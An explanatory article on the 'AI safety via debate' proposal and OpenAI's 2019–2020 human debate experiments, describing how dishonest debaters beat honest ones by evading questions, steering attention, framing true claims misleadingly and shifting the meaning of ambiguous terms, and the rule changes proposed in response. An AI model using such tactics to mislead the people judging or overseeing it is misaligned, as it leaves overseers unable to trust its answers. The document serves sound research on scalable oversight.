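# Human debate experiments: how dishonest debaters beat honest ones, and the rule changes proposed in response

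## What the human debate experiments were meant to test

In AI safety research, debate is a proposed method for getting trustworthy answers from a system that knows more than the person supervising it. Two experts defend rival answers to a question, and a less expert judge decides which answer is better. In the original 2018 proposal, the experts were AI systems and the judge was a human. AI systems at the time could not argue well enough in ordinary language, so a team at OpenAI ran debates in 2019 and 2020 with people in every role, and assigned one of the two debaters to defend a wrong answer. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win. The team changed the rules to stop most of these tactics but found no remedy for one.

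### Supervising an expert

A layperson who hires a physicist to answer physics questions, and pays according to how good the answers look, will encourage lazy and wrong answers. The pay rewards answers that sound right, which are often easier to produce than answers that are right. This example comes from *Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI on their work in the second half of 2019. Developers train many AI systems similarly, by having people rate outputs and making highly rated ones more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. It has already gone wrong in small ways. In one OpenAI project, a simulated agent learned a behaviour that was wrong in three dimensions but looked correct in the flat video clip the human evaluators watched.

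Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, sorted tasks by how much help a supervisor needs. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph. They cannot perform others but can recognise when they are done correctly; the paper's example is a robot's backflip. For harder tasks, a person cannot tell whether a finished answer is right. A second system could point out a flaw, but the person may be unable to judge whether the flaw is real, so that criticism needs to be criticised in turn, and so on. In a debate, two players continue this exchange until they reach something the person can decide.

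### The 2018 proposal

In the game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to some limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "the winner is whoever said the most useful true thing". One player's win is the other's loss. Developers would train an AI system by having it play this game against copies of itself, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go. After training, the system can answer a question without a debate, because it has learned to give the answers it could defend in one.

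Irving and his co-authors based the whole scheme on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They said that whether this is true in a particular setting is an empirical question. If it is, telling the truth is the best way to win, so training a system to win also trains it to be honest. Otherwise, the same training makes the system very good at misleading people.

The running example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the judge leans towards her. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, she resigns. The judge never hears about the beaches, Alaska's pleasant summers or Hawaii. If Alice had switched to Hawaii halfway through,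 she would have lost, because switching concedes that she could not defend Alaska against Bali.

The complete case for one destination is a tree of points and counterpoints too large for anyone to read in full. A debate follows a single path through the tree. The judge can treat that path as representative only because each player has a strong incentive to steer towards the opponent's weakest point. When a strong player attacks the claim about the passport and fails, the judge can infer that the other available attacks were probably no better. If strong players do not reliably go for the weakest point, or if the opponent can keep them from reaching it, the judge learns very little from the path.

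### What a short debate can settle in theory

The mathematical case for debate comes from complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory a problem demands. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a simple algorithm, $H$, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows only moderately with the size of the question $q$. Working alone, such a judge can settle the problems in the class P. Give the judge one adviser, who supplies a piece of evidence $x$ for the judge to check, and the reach extends to the class NP. A filled-in sudoku grid is evidence of this sort, hard to find and easy to check. With two opposed advisers who alternate, the question becomes whether Alice has a move such that, whatever Bob replies, she has another move, and so on until the judge says yes:

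$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots)$$

If the number of turns may also grow moderately with the size of the question, this game covers every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is finding the winner of a Go position under perfect play, provided the Go game has a limit on its number of turns. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can follow only a short exchange can therefore settle questions whose full solution would need an extremely long search.

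Counting prime numbers shows how. Suppose Alice claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The judge does not count them. Alice has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and she says five up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. The second figure is true, so the error must be in the first, and Bob challenges that one. Alice splits again: three primes up to 5 and two from 6 to 10. Bob challenges the second figure, since 7 is the only prime there. She says one from 6 to 8 and one from 9 to 10. Bob challenges the last figure, and Alice must now name either 9 or 10 as prime. She says 9, the judge notices that 9 is three times three, and Alice loses. She could have won only by giving the true count at the start. The judge only had to check that the parts added up and test one number. A range of $2^{100}$ numbers is far too large for any computer to go through one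 by one, but a hundred such halvings would narrow it to a single number.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how little of the transcript the judge has to read. They concluded that, for every problem that debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the question's size. One debater writes out an entire computation, the other names a single step as wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. If the computation has about a million elementary logical operations, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which operation is in dispute and three more to check it.

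These theorems leave out a lot, mostly about people. In the prime example, Bob always knew which half contained the error, so he must have been able to count primes over enormous ranges. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never errs on the final small step. Irving and colleagues offered the results as analogies and listed reasons to doubt that human judges would perform as well. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, a habit psychologists call belief bias. A person may be unable to keep a long debate in mind, even if they can check each step on its own. Some disputes may never reduce to a step that a layperson can check, because every version uses concepts the layperson lacks.

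### People in place of AI systems

The 2018 paper included one experiment with machines. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. In the debate version, an honest player and a lying player each committed to a digit, then took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest player won 88.9% of the games. In a variant, the liar did not have to commit, and any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar. The honest player's share fell to 74.4%. The players exchanged no words, so the game could not show anything about language, but a liar who was free to change its answer already did much better than one who had to stick to it.

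To test debate in language, the researchers used human players. In their first game, two debaters look at a photograph of a cat or a dog, and a judge who cannot see it has to decide which animal it shows. The debaters may say anything and draw rectangles on a blank background. Each may also reveal one true pixel. If the honest player says a rectangle contains a cat's green eye, the liar has to invent another green object, such as a blade of grass. The honest player then asks why there is no green just above or below it. The disagreement narrows to one pixel, which the honest player reveals. The researchers found lying "extremely difficult" in informal play. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the company's plain-language announcement, adds that the players usually limited how fast the judge could ask questions, to be fair to the liar, since making up a detailed lie takes effort.

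That handicap points to a weakness of the test. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, called for social scientists to help run debates with people in every role, and illustrated this weakness with the cat-and-dog game. A judge could ask both players to name as many details of the picture as they can in 15 seconds. The honest player reads them off and the liar stumbles, but this result reflects a limit of human fluency that would not carry over to an AI system.

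The researchers used people because how well humans judge debates is a question about psychology, which could be studied without waiting for better AI. Their intuition was that debate would help judges above some threshold of ability reach better verdicts than they would alone, but would worsen the biases of judges below it. Nobody knew which side of the threshold people were on.

In an early trial, two experts in theoretical computer science debated whether two classes of problems are probably equal, with a layperson as judge. The layperson picked the dishonest debater because of a simple misunderstanding of the question, which the honest debater could have cleared up in a sentence but never noticed. In a second debate, the organisers let a judge ask questions throughout. Irving and Askell's main lesson was that the structure of a debate matters a great deal.

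### The OpenAI experiments of 2019 and 2020

Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving took up the work at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. They first planned a study resembling a conventional psychology experiment, in which two debaters would alternate free-text statements of up to 350 characters. Many paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, would read the transcripts and choose an answer. The team would compare these judges' accuracy with their accuracy before seeing any argument, and with a harder baseline, their accuracy after reading a single explanation that might support either the correct or the incorrect answer. Later researchers built a similar comparison, consultancy, in which the judge talks to one expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

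The team first suspected the judges, because online workers try to finish tasks as fast as they can, even after screening. The researchers brought in better judges and let them talk with the debaters, but the debates still did not work reliably, "even with very smart and motivated judges who spent ~an hour". This suggests that careless judging was not the main problem. In the theory, the honest player directs the debate to the flaw in the liar's argument, as Bob did with the primes. In these debates, the liar could often evade the point and draw attention elsewhere, so the team moved towards structured rounds.

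Barnes and colleagues therefore gave up the statistical comparison, because beating a baseline would not have told them whether honesty had the systematic advantage that the theory predicts. They set a cruder and much higher bar. Judges should identify the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most 10 minutes to read the debate and decide. Everyone involved should also feel that the dishonest side was at a fundamental disadvantage. A few debates are enough to show that a protocol falls well short of 90%.

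From then on the team ran debates mostly with its own members and contractors. If the honest side won reliably, they tried harder to break the protocol, with more debates, harder questions, deliberate attacks or a bounty for anyone who could beat it. If the honest side lost, they looked for the tactic responsible, described it as exactly as they could with examples or a theoretical model, designed a rule to block it, made the rule simple enough for people to follow, and ran debates again. They hoped to end with either a protocol that held up against the hardest questions and most devious strategies anyone could think of, or a clear demonstration that debate cannot work for some class of questions.

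### Questions and judges

The debates needed questions with known answers that intelligent people still get wrong. The team took them from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require an understanding of concepts and little calculation. In one puzzle, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the reader has to decide whether the water level will rise, fall or stay the same when the ice melts. It stays practically the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water, the melted ice fills exactly that space, and the air in the bubble weighs almost nothing. The correct answer is short, but a dishonest debater has many ways to mislead people because the bubble, the ice and the water below the surface are so easy to confuse.

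The researchers had also tried questions about a text that the debaters could read in full while the judge saw only short quotations, a format that later reading-comprehension experiments took up. They preferred physics because it forces judges to deal with concepts that are unfamiliar to them, a difficulty any useful debate method will meet. They drew up six requirements for a good question:

1. Attentive, intelligent judges often get it wrong, while debaters reliably get it right.
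2. The experimenters understand the problem well enough to see which claims in a debate are true.
3. No single knock-down argument settles it.
4. It needs little formal mathematics. The team was fairly confident that debate works there and wanted to study fuzzier reasoning.
5. The debaters know the answer because they understand the problem, and not merely because they have seen it demonstrated.
6. Anyone who understands the problem agrees on one right answer.

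The fifth requirement ruled out a promising puzzle about the odd behaviour of slinky springs. Videos show beyond doubt what a slinky does, but none of the debaters or experimenters could find a convincing explanation of why, so a judge would have had no reasoning to follow. The sixth ruled out several more puzzles, because while preparing the dishonest side, the team sometimes discovered that the wording allowed a second reading and that the "wrong" answer had a decent case.

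The researchers assigned one debater to defend the correct answer and stay honest throughout, and the other to defend a clearly worse answer. The 2018 proposal doesn't assign answers. Both AI debaters may choose the same true one, which the proposal presents as an advantage because neither is rewarded for fooling the judge. Human players need assigned answers because two people left to choose might both tell the truth out of habit, and the experiment would then not test whether lying wins debates. The researchers told judges that exactly one of the players was trying to be helpful and make true claims. Judges could therefore accept any claim both players agreed on and rule against whichever player they caught misleading them, instead of weighing two large arguments against each other.

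The experiments needed judges who reasoned well but did not know much physics. *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano's report of December 2020, says in an appendix that workers recruited through the online service Positly gave poor verdicts, at least partly because they paid too little attention or reasoned badly. The team wrote a short test of attention and critical reasoning and combined it with a quiz of physics problems much easier than those in the debates. It accepted only people who got all five reasoning questions right and at least one of the easy physics problems wrong. The physics condition was there because a judge who knows physics can ignore the debaters and work out the answer, which makes that judge a poor model of a person overseeing an AI system that knows far more than that person does.

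The team also had to keep debates from turning into arguments over what the puzzle meant, such as whether an ice cube sat in fresh water or whether the weight of air could be neglected. A dishonest debater could win on such points without the result showing anything about debate. Longer problem statements would not have removed every ambiguity, so the researchers added a "question-definer", a person whom debaters could ask what the wording meant and whose rulings were final. The question-definer knew no more physics than a judge and saw neither the debate nor the answer to that puzzle, but could read other problems from the same set to learn what simplifications the author usually made. These rulings clarified only the question, and debaters still exploited ambiguous words in their own arguments.

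### What kind of evidence the debates provide

Neither of the two OpenAI reports states how many debates the team ran, how often honesty won, overall or under each set of rules, or how much a new rule changed the outcome. They illustrate tactics with transcript excerpts, argument diagrams and small formal models. In one case, a puzzle about water squirting from two pipes, Barnes played both debaters. In an April 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the AI safety podcast AXRP, she described having people pretend to be AI models and seeing what happened when they played to win, and said that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for it. When a reader of the December 2020 report asked whether the team had shown its hardest dishonest arguments to outside experts to see if they could find the flaw, she replied, "Not systematically".

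The team planned a more rigorous test. In August 2020 it published *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, which asked for volunteers to attack the rules and offered $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters. Barnes wrote that the team would start with a handful of adversaries and expected them to expose faults in the experiment itself. If the protocol survived, the team would probably recruit a larger group or offer prizes for dishonest wins. The report that followed in December contains no tally of such contests.

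This work therefore cannot show how often a liar wins, but it can show that a protocol fails, because training an AI system to win is a search for whatever strategy wins. Suppose there are fifty dishonest strategies, of which forty-nine always fail and one succeeds four times in five. If all fifty are used equally often, the honest side wins more than 98% of its debates. But a system trained on this game will drift towards the one strategy that works and then use it every time. Irving and Askell had warned that an experiment with debaters picked at random might find that honesty wins and miss the lie that practised debaters would discover. A protocol works only if the best available strategy is honest, so one dishonest strategy that wins repeatedly is enough to rule it out, without any statistics. Because a single win could be luck, the team wanted each failure in the form of a tactic that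 others could repeat.

Barnes told Filan that the team worried as much about dishonest debaters who could force a draw as about those who could win, because a method that keeps ending in draws is useless.

A fair objection to this reasoning from human losses is that an honest debater may lose by missing a reply that a stronger debater would have found, whereas in the proposed training both sides would be equally able copies of one system. Judges might also improve with practice. Some remedies are possible only with machines, such as saving a copy of an AI debater midway through an argument. A human defeat therefore counts for more when one can explain why the honest debater had no good reply under the rules than when a good reply existed and the debater was slow to see it.

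More capable AI debaters could presumably break any protocol that people can, and they might also break one that people had tried and failed to break. A protocol's success in the human experiments would therefore be harder to interpret than its failure. Barnes and colleagues conceded this in a footnote, where they call it "a very hard problem" to be confident in a protocol against debaters of more than human skill. Barnes hoped to go somewhat further than listing failed attacks, by arguing that a given rule shuts out a whole class of dishonest strategies.

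## Evading questions and steering the debate

The first tactics that beat the honest side required no special knowledge of physics. In the free-text debates of 2019, Barnes and colleagues saw dishonest debaters ignore questions and requests to focus on one part of the argument, pretend to misunderstand them, or complain that they were too vague. Often the debate never narrowed to a disagreement, and the debaters kept restating the most compelling part of their case in slightly different words.

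In one debate about melting ice, the honest debater had just got the opponent to agree on an earlier point. The honest debater then asked whether the water level would still stay the same after an iceberg melted if it had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied from place to place. The answer is yes, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water however that weight is spread. An iceberg with an air bubble in it is just an extreme case of uneven density, so an opponent who said yes would have conceded most of the debate. Saying no would have been a plain error that the honest debater could attack.

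The dishonest debater instead asked what "the density varying" meant and whether the overall density was meant to stay constant. They then asked why the honest debater had given the same answer for two cases with different densities, labelled A and W (presumably for icebergs containing air and water). Barnes and colleagues interpreted the first questions as stalling and the last as an attempt to take control of the debate.

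A sincere debater could have sent the same reply. Whether the overall density stays constant sounds sensible to check, and a judge who knows little physics cannot see that it makes no difference here. The honest debater now has to explain why it makes no difference and also answer the new question, or look evasive too, and the limit of 350 characters per statement leaves little room for both. By the time the honest debater returns to the question about the uneven ice, the judge has read about several other things and may think the debater is repeating a point already covered.

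### Why the judge loses track

A single turn in a free-text debate can contain a claim, an answer, an objection and a question, and the transcript does not mark which of them are still open. The judges found it hard to track which objections and questions the debaters had dealt with. A judge who loses track will probably decide on a general impression of who argued better, and the dishonest debater can make a good impression without ever defending the weak step in their argument.

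In the theorem of Irving and colleagues, the judge is an algorithm that reads a fixed sequence of moves, and a programmer can write it so that any player who skips a required answer loses. Alice had to split her count of primes because refusing would have immediately lost her the game. In a free-text debate, a dishonest debater in Alice's position can avoid splitting the count by steering the debate toward what "range" means.

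Much of the case for debate depends on the honest debater being able to choose any claim and have the whole debate decided on it. A liar can then use only claims that survive close inspection, and it is hard to build a case for a wrong answer from those. If the liar can avoid that inspection, a claim only has to sound good until the debate ends. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano still described free text as a format that gives the dishonest debater plenty of evasive tactics. They were unsure how much a liar would gain there from more elaborate arguments, since a liar could already draw attention away from the weak parts or deliberately misread the opponent.

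### True claims in a misleading frame

Some dishonest debaters answered every question and still won. They broke the problem down in the wrong way, then made claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer within that breakdown.

The ice cube with a bubble shows how this can work. A dishonest debater could argue that the water level falls when the cube melts, because the cube and its bubble take up more space than the meltwater, and the bubble's space disappears when the air escapes. Both of these reasons are true, and by giving them the debater leads the judge to compare the total volume before and after, which makes a falling level seem obvious. But only the volume below the waterline affects the level, and the meltwater fills exactly that volume, because all the volume that disappears was above the water.

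An honest debater who looks for a false claim to attack will not find one. They can say that total volume is the wrong thing to look at, but this only criticises the other side's explanation without giving the judge another to replace it. Barnes and colleagues noticed that honest debaters did worse when they could only attack the dishonest case than when they presented a constructive argument. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who gave the team feedback, had a related worry. In policy debate, a competitive format in American schools and colleges, attack and defence are known to be unequal tasks, as are building a case and tearing one down. The team was also concerned that speaking first or last might itself be an advantage.

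It therefore proposed a symmetrical format. Both debaters would move at the same time, and each would have to make a positive case and could attack the other's.

### The structured rules

The team tried formal styles of argument and ways of making debaters commit to positions in advance. By the end of 2019 it had settled on a game of rounds:

1. A round opens with a claim and an objection to it. One debater defends the claim and the other defends the objection. The judge will have to decide whether the claim together with the objection is more accurate and helpful than the claim on its own.
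2. Both debaters write an argument at the same time, made up of two to four supporting claims. The whole argument, including the claim or objection at the top, can have at most 250 characters.
3. Both then write objections to the other's argument, again at the same time and within 250 characters. An objection can target one claim or the way the whole argument fits together.
4. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection they have received. A conceded objection becomes part of that debater's own argument. To challenge one is to accept that the whole debate may turn on it.
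5. One challenged objection, with the claim it attacks, becomes the subject of the next round. The debaters drop everything else. (The team let the dishonest debater choose which one, as a worst case.)
6. Each new round lowers a depth limit by one. The debate ends when the limit reaches zero or when no challenged objection is left. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

With this type of recursion, the judge no longer has to keep track of the debate. The judge receives all the rounds in one document but reads the earlier ones only to understand what the final claims mean. By August 2020, judges had five minutes for the final round, according to *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*.

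A 250-character limit allows about 40 words for up to five statements. To save space, debaters could number a piece of text and refer to it by that number, as in "(3) implies (4)", and the judge could rely on each number referring to the right text.

The tactics from the ice debate have no obvious use in this game. A debater must either concede an objection or challenge it, so they cannot ignore it. They can reply with a question about something else only if they phrase it as an objection, which the other side can then concede or challenge. Repeating their best point achieves nothing once the next round is about a different point. Since both arguments arrive together, neither debater can set the terms of the discussion before the other has spoken.

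### The prime count, round by round

Barnes and colleagues illustrated the rules with the same false count of primes. In the first round, the dishonest debater defends nine and the honest debater defends the objection that there are eight. The dishonest debater might split the total as Alice did, into five primes up to 10 and four above. Under these rules, the honest debater must also support a total, and can split eight into four and four.

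The honest debater then objects that there are only four primes up to 10. If the dishonest debater concedes this, the correction becomes part of their own argument, which is then that four and four add up to nine. This is obviously wrong, so the dishonest debater challenges the objection, and it becomes the subject of the second round.

There the dishonest debater splits the five into three and two, again like Alice, and the honest debater objects that there is only one prime from 6 to 10. The dishonest debater challenges this too, since conceding would commit them to saying that three and one add up to five.

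The third round is about five numbers: 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. No objections remain at the end, so the judge checks each number, finds that only 7 is prime, and rules for the honest debater.

This debate recurses twice, so it just fits within a depth limit of two. If the limit had been one, the judge would have had to compare the totals for the numbers up to 10, which is still easy. For a range of $2^{100}$ numbers, a limit that low would leave a final claim as uncheckable as the first. The limit has to be high enough for the debaters to narrow the dispute to something the judge can check, and nobody knows in advance how many rounds a question in physics will need.

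Deciding the debate on the last round is also hard on honest debaters. One careless sub-claim can lose them the whole debate, even if their answer is correct and the rest of their case is good. Conceding offers some protection, since they can accept a fair correction and continue with the improved argument. But they still have to be right about every claim they choose to defend, with only 40 words at a time to do it.

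The arithmetic example also makes the method look better than it is, because a sum is unambiguously right or wrong. Claims about ice and water can change meaning when a debater takes them out of context, and the structured rounds made this ambiguity much more visible.

### Assuming that one debater is honest

Telling judges to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest was safe in the human experiments because the researchers had assigned the roles. It might not be safe in training, where two copies of an AI system could both lie.

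Barnes and colleagues defended the assumption with an argument from game theory. Let $p(s)$ be the probability that an honest player beats a player who uses some dishonest strategy $s$, when the judge makes this assumption. Suppose that

$$p(s) > \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{for every dishonest strategy } s.$$

Two equally able honest players each win half of their debates. If one of them switches to $s$, their chance of winning drops to $1 - p(s)$, which is less than half, so there is nothing to gain by lying. Now take two liars. At least one of them wins no more than half the time, and that player would do better by becoming honest. The best play is therefore honest, and it doesn't matter how badly the judge decides between two liars, because those verdicts never enter the argument. (Whether a system still in training would get that far is less clear, since it may start out in debates where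 nobody is fully honest.)

All of this depends on the inequality holding for every strategy, but the human experiments repeatedly revealed strategies for which it did not hold. A reader commenting on the report noted that a debater caught in a falsehood can start arguing that the point is irrelevant. The structured rules make this harder because the debaters can discuss only the point in dispute. But the judge must decide whether adding an objection makes a claim more accurate *and helpful*, so a debater can still argue that a correct objection is unhelpful.

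### What a conceded objection tells the judge

When a debate ends because no challenged objections remain, the judge has to decide what to infer from the debaters' choices. The team told judges to assume that they would more likely than not have accepted any conceded objection if the debaters had argued it out. It also told them to assume that the remaining claims had no obvious objection they would probably have accepted. Barnes and colleagues were "pretty sure" that this was wrong.

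Suppose the dishonest debater has only a 10% chance of winning. Any objection with a better than 10% chance of success is then worth raising. Say they raise one that the judge would accept 30% of the time. If the honest debater challenges it and it becomes the subject of the next round, the honest debater's chance of winning falls from 90% to 70%. If the honest debater concedes it and the judge doesn't think it matters much, that chance might fall only to 85%. So the honest debater concedes an objection that the judge would probably have rejected, and the judge, following the instructions, treats it as probably valid.

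If judges do this, conceding hurts a debater more than the 85% figure suggests, and the honest debater may prefer to challenge. Debaters will then concede only strong objections, which makes the judge's assumption more accurate. The right inference for the judge therefore depends on how debaters decide, which in turn depends on what they expect the judge to infer. The team left this problem open.

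The same arithmetic undermines the second assumption. An honest debater with a 90% chance of winning the debate has reason not to challenge a false claim if they would win an argument about it only 80% of the time. A claim may therefore go unchallenged even though the judge would probably have rejected it.

Evasion and steering don't affect the prime debate, where the judge can check the final round directly. They matter more for physics questions, where the judge can check less of the final round and so has to rely more on what the debaters chose to dispute.

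### Repairing the frame

The rounds forced debaters to answer objections, but did not always expose a misleading frame. Barnes and Christiano describe dishonest arguments in which every claim is correct and only the overall implication misleads. If the honest debater has to pick one of these claims for the next round, that round will be about a true claim, and the dishonest debater will win it.

To address this, they added another question to each argument: "given the questions and answers provided in this round, which answer is better?" They called an argument over this question a meta-debate. The 2019 rules already allowed objections to the structure of an argument, but now every round included a question about the link between the supporting claims and the conclusion.

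With this addition, the list of possible targets is complete. Suppose a debater supports a conclusion $C$ with claims $c_1, \ldots, c_n$. Taken together, the claims and the statement

$$(c_1 \wedge \cdots \wedge c_n) \rightarrow C$$

guarantee that $C$ is true. If $C$ is false, then at least one claim or the statement linking them must be false too. The honest debater always has something to attack, as the theory requires, and doesn't have to pretend that a true claim is false in order to object to the way the opponent uses it.

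In the ice cube example, the honest debater would accept that the cube takes up more space than its meltwater and that the air escapes, then move the debate to the meta-question of whether these facts favour a falling level. In the new round, they can ask whether the volume that disappears was above or below the waterline. The dishonest debater must then replace a misleading way of looking at the problem with a specific claim about where that volume was. They can either accept that it was above, which ruins their argument, or say that it was below, which is false and which the honest debater can pursue in the next round.

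A meta-question about a misleading frame only helps if the honest debater can get the debate to address it, which depends on who chooses the branch. Debating it also takes up a round, and the next argument may have a misleading frame of its own. If the debate reaches its depth limit at a meta-question, the judge faces several true claims and a disagreement over what they imply, much as in a free-text debate.

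### Which answer is better

Another rule change concerned what the judge decides. Calling a claim true or false can be awkward even when everyone knows the facts. Barnes and Christiano give the example "The King of France is bald". France has no king, so the sentence is hardly true, but calling it false may suggest that France has a king who isn't bald. A debater who wants to waste time can argue at length about whether such a sentence is true or false.

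Under the revised rules, debaters argue over which answer to a question is better. Each supports their position with sub-questions and answers, and can propose a different answer to any of the opponent's sub-questions. If the question is whether the King of France is bald, an honest debater can reply that there is no such person, which is a better answer than yes or no. An opponent who objects that the claim is neither true nor false must present that objection as an answer, so the judge can compare it with the alternative.

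This helps with at least some badly posed questions. A reader of the earlier report had raised the question of whether viruses are alive, which people have dealt with by understanding the complications and giving up on a yes or no. Under the revised rules, an answer that explains the complications can win. The same reader pointed out that this helps less with questions of value, because someone who has to choose between two actions must still choose, even after agreeing that "right" is too vague a word for the difference between them.

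Without measurements, the case for both changes is mostly a logical one, and a weak judge can still pick the worse answer.

### Borrowing from competitive debate

People who argue for sport have long had to deal with opponents who dodge and stall. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a post of May 2026 by a former competitive debater, proposed borrowing the rules of policy debate. Its author had seen a project at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, in which AI critics held back their best criticism until the final turn, when nobody could reply. (The author found the two OpenAI reports only the day after posting.)

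A round of policy debate has two teams of two and lasts about 90 minutes. Each speaker gives a constructive speech, which lasts eight minutes at high-school level, and an opponent then questions them for three. Shorter rebuttals follow, in which speakers may develop existing arguments but not introduce new ones. The order of the teams flips for the rebuttals, so the affirmative side, which has the burden of proof, speaks both first and last in the round. But the flip also leaves its first rebuttal only five minutes to answer thirteen minutes of opposing speeches.

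These rules handle last-minute surprises differently from OpenAI's. In policy debate, the judge has to recognise a new argument and disregard it. To do that, the judge must keep track of the whole exchange, which judges of the free-text debates found hard. The OpenAI rounds require the judge to remember less, but they discard most of both cases. Policy debaters also read at around 300 words a minute to fit in more arguments. A character limit makes speed useless, though the author wondered whether AI debaters under a tight limit would switch to a compressed language that people can't read.

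The post offers no experimental results, and two experienced debaters who replied to it were sceptical. David Africa, who has won a major international tournament, thought researchers could learn more from human formats about how debate fails than about how to make it work. He said debaters adopt whatever judges reward, such as speaking very fast and misusing phrases like "structural reasons". Ethan Elasky, a former competitor who now works on debate for AI safety, added that the most competitive formats have dropped nearly all their rules except the speech times and the names of the two sides, and that debaters often don't even discuss the announced topic.

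Elasky suggested remedies for arguments made too late in a debate. The rules could require each side to present its full case at the start, and after that make only arguments that respond directly to something new. The debaters could also speak simultaneously, as in the OpenAI rounds. He warned that simultaneous speeches alone would not solve the problem, because both sides might save their best material for the end. He also thought a protocol like the one used in the MATS project would need to reward concessions, or debaters would have no reason to make any.

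If both debaters must write out their full case in advance, debate can settle only problems in the class complexity theorists call MA, in which a judge with some access to randomness can check one written proof of moderate length. Following a single path through a tree was meant to let debate settle problems beyond this class. A reader of Barnes and Christiano's report had similarly suggested that both debaters write down their whole argument first and then quote from each other's. Barnes replied that this was close to how she imagined people would run debates in practice, but that it worked only for arguments short enough to write down.

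## Shifting the meaning of a claim, and cross-examination as the remedy

The structured rounds limited the debate to one small claim at a time, and dishonest debaters responded by changing what the claim meant. Nobody can define their terms carefully in 250 characters, and a judge who knows little physics may not notice that a familiar phrase has two meanings.

Barnes and colleagues set out the tactic as an argument in two steps. To defend a false conclusion $Y$, the dishonest debater claims that

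1. $X$ is true, and
2. $X$ implies $Y$.

$X$ can reasonably be read as $X_1$, which is true but does not imply $Y$, or as $X_2$, which implies $Y$ but is false. If the honest debater challenges whether $X$ is true, the dishonest debater says they meant $X_1$ and defends that. If the honest debater challenges whether $X$ implies $Y$, the dishonest debater says they meant $X_2$ and wins that argument too.

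No single reading makes both steps true. The case for recursion depends on the honest debater always having a false step to attack, and a false conclusion guarantees one only if the words keep the same meaning throughout the argument. Here the dishonest debater picks the meaning after hearing which step the honest debater is attacking, so the step the judge examines is always true.

This closely resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone argues for a bold claim and, when challenged, says they only meant a modest one. An attentive audience can catch this by remembering the bold version. In a debate with recursion, however, the judge bases the decision on the last round, which concerns only one of the two steps, and may never see the two readings side by side. As Barnes told Filan, someone who sees a phrase in one context can easily read it one way and not realise that this conflicts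 with a context they don't see.

### "Between" and "the iceberg"

The false count of primes is a small example of a shift in meaning. The dishonest debater says that there are five primes up to 10, because there are three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the two primes are 5 and 7, but the debater has counted 5 twice, so the figures don't add up to the number of primes up to 10. If "between" excludes 5, the figures can be added, but the second is wrong because 7 is the only prime in that range.

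A harder example came from a physics debate about an iceberg that contains a large air bubble and floats in a tub of water. One debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. (An object's displacement is the volume of water it pushes aside.)

Suppose the ice weighs 900 grams and the air almost nothing. The iceberg floats when it displaces 900 millilitres of water. At first, 700 millilitres of ice and 200 millilitres of trapped air are below the waterline. When the air escapes and water fills the hole, the iceberg sinks until 900 millilitres of ice are below the waterline. The ice alone now displaces 900 millilitres instead of 700, but the total displacement is still 900, so no water spills.

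"The displacement of the iceberg increases" is therefore true if "the iceberg" means only the ice, and false if it includes the air. Water would spill only if the total displacement of ice and air increased. The dishonest debater could talk about the ice alone when the opponent disputed that the displacement increases, and about the whole iceberg when the opponent disputed that the water would spill.

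Barnes and colleagues list several more ambiguities in the phrase "the displacement due to the iceberg". "Due to" could refer to the space that the ice takes up below the waterline or to the water that its weight pushes aside. The second amount is larger because some of the space below the waterline is air. "Weight" could mean mass times gravity or the force with which the iceberg presses down, and these differ slightly because the surrounding air holds the iceberg up a little. The displacement could also be of air as well as water. Whether a sentence about the iceberg is correct can depend on any of these differences.

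The honest debater can try to explain the switch to the judge, but Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations did not work reliably. In their example, the honest debater replies that the opponent first used the claim to argue that the total amount of displaced water increases, but now defends only an increase due to the ice. The full wording takes up about 220 of the 250 characters, and the judge has to compare two rounds to follow it. Volume and displacement are fairly easy ideas, and the researchers expected the problem to get much worse with concepts that judges find stranger.

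### Why the judge cannot punish ambiguity

If judges were told to rule against anyone who makes an ambiguous claim, honest debaters would lose too, because they write under the same character limit and being brief inevitably makes some of their claims ambiguous.

Recursion makes this problem worse. When debaters separate a claim from the surrounding argument, it often loses the context that made its meaning clear, so a judge who reads only the last round is more likely to misunderstand it than one who has followed the whole discussion.

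When a claim has just two readings, the honest debater can ask which one the opponent means. Ambiguity becomes dangerous when an exact explanation of a concept would be too long for the judge to read. Any explanation short enough to read then leaves at least two readings open, and the dishonest debater can still choose between them later.

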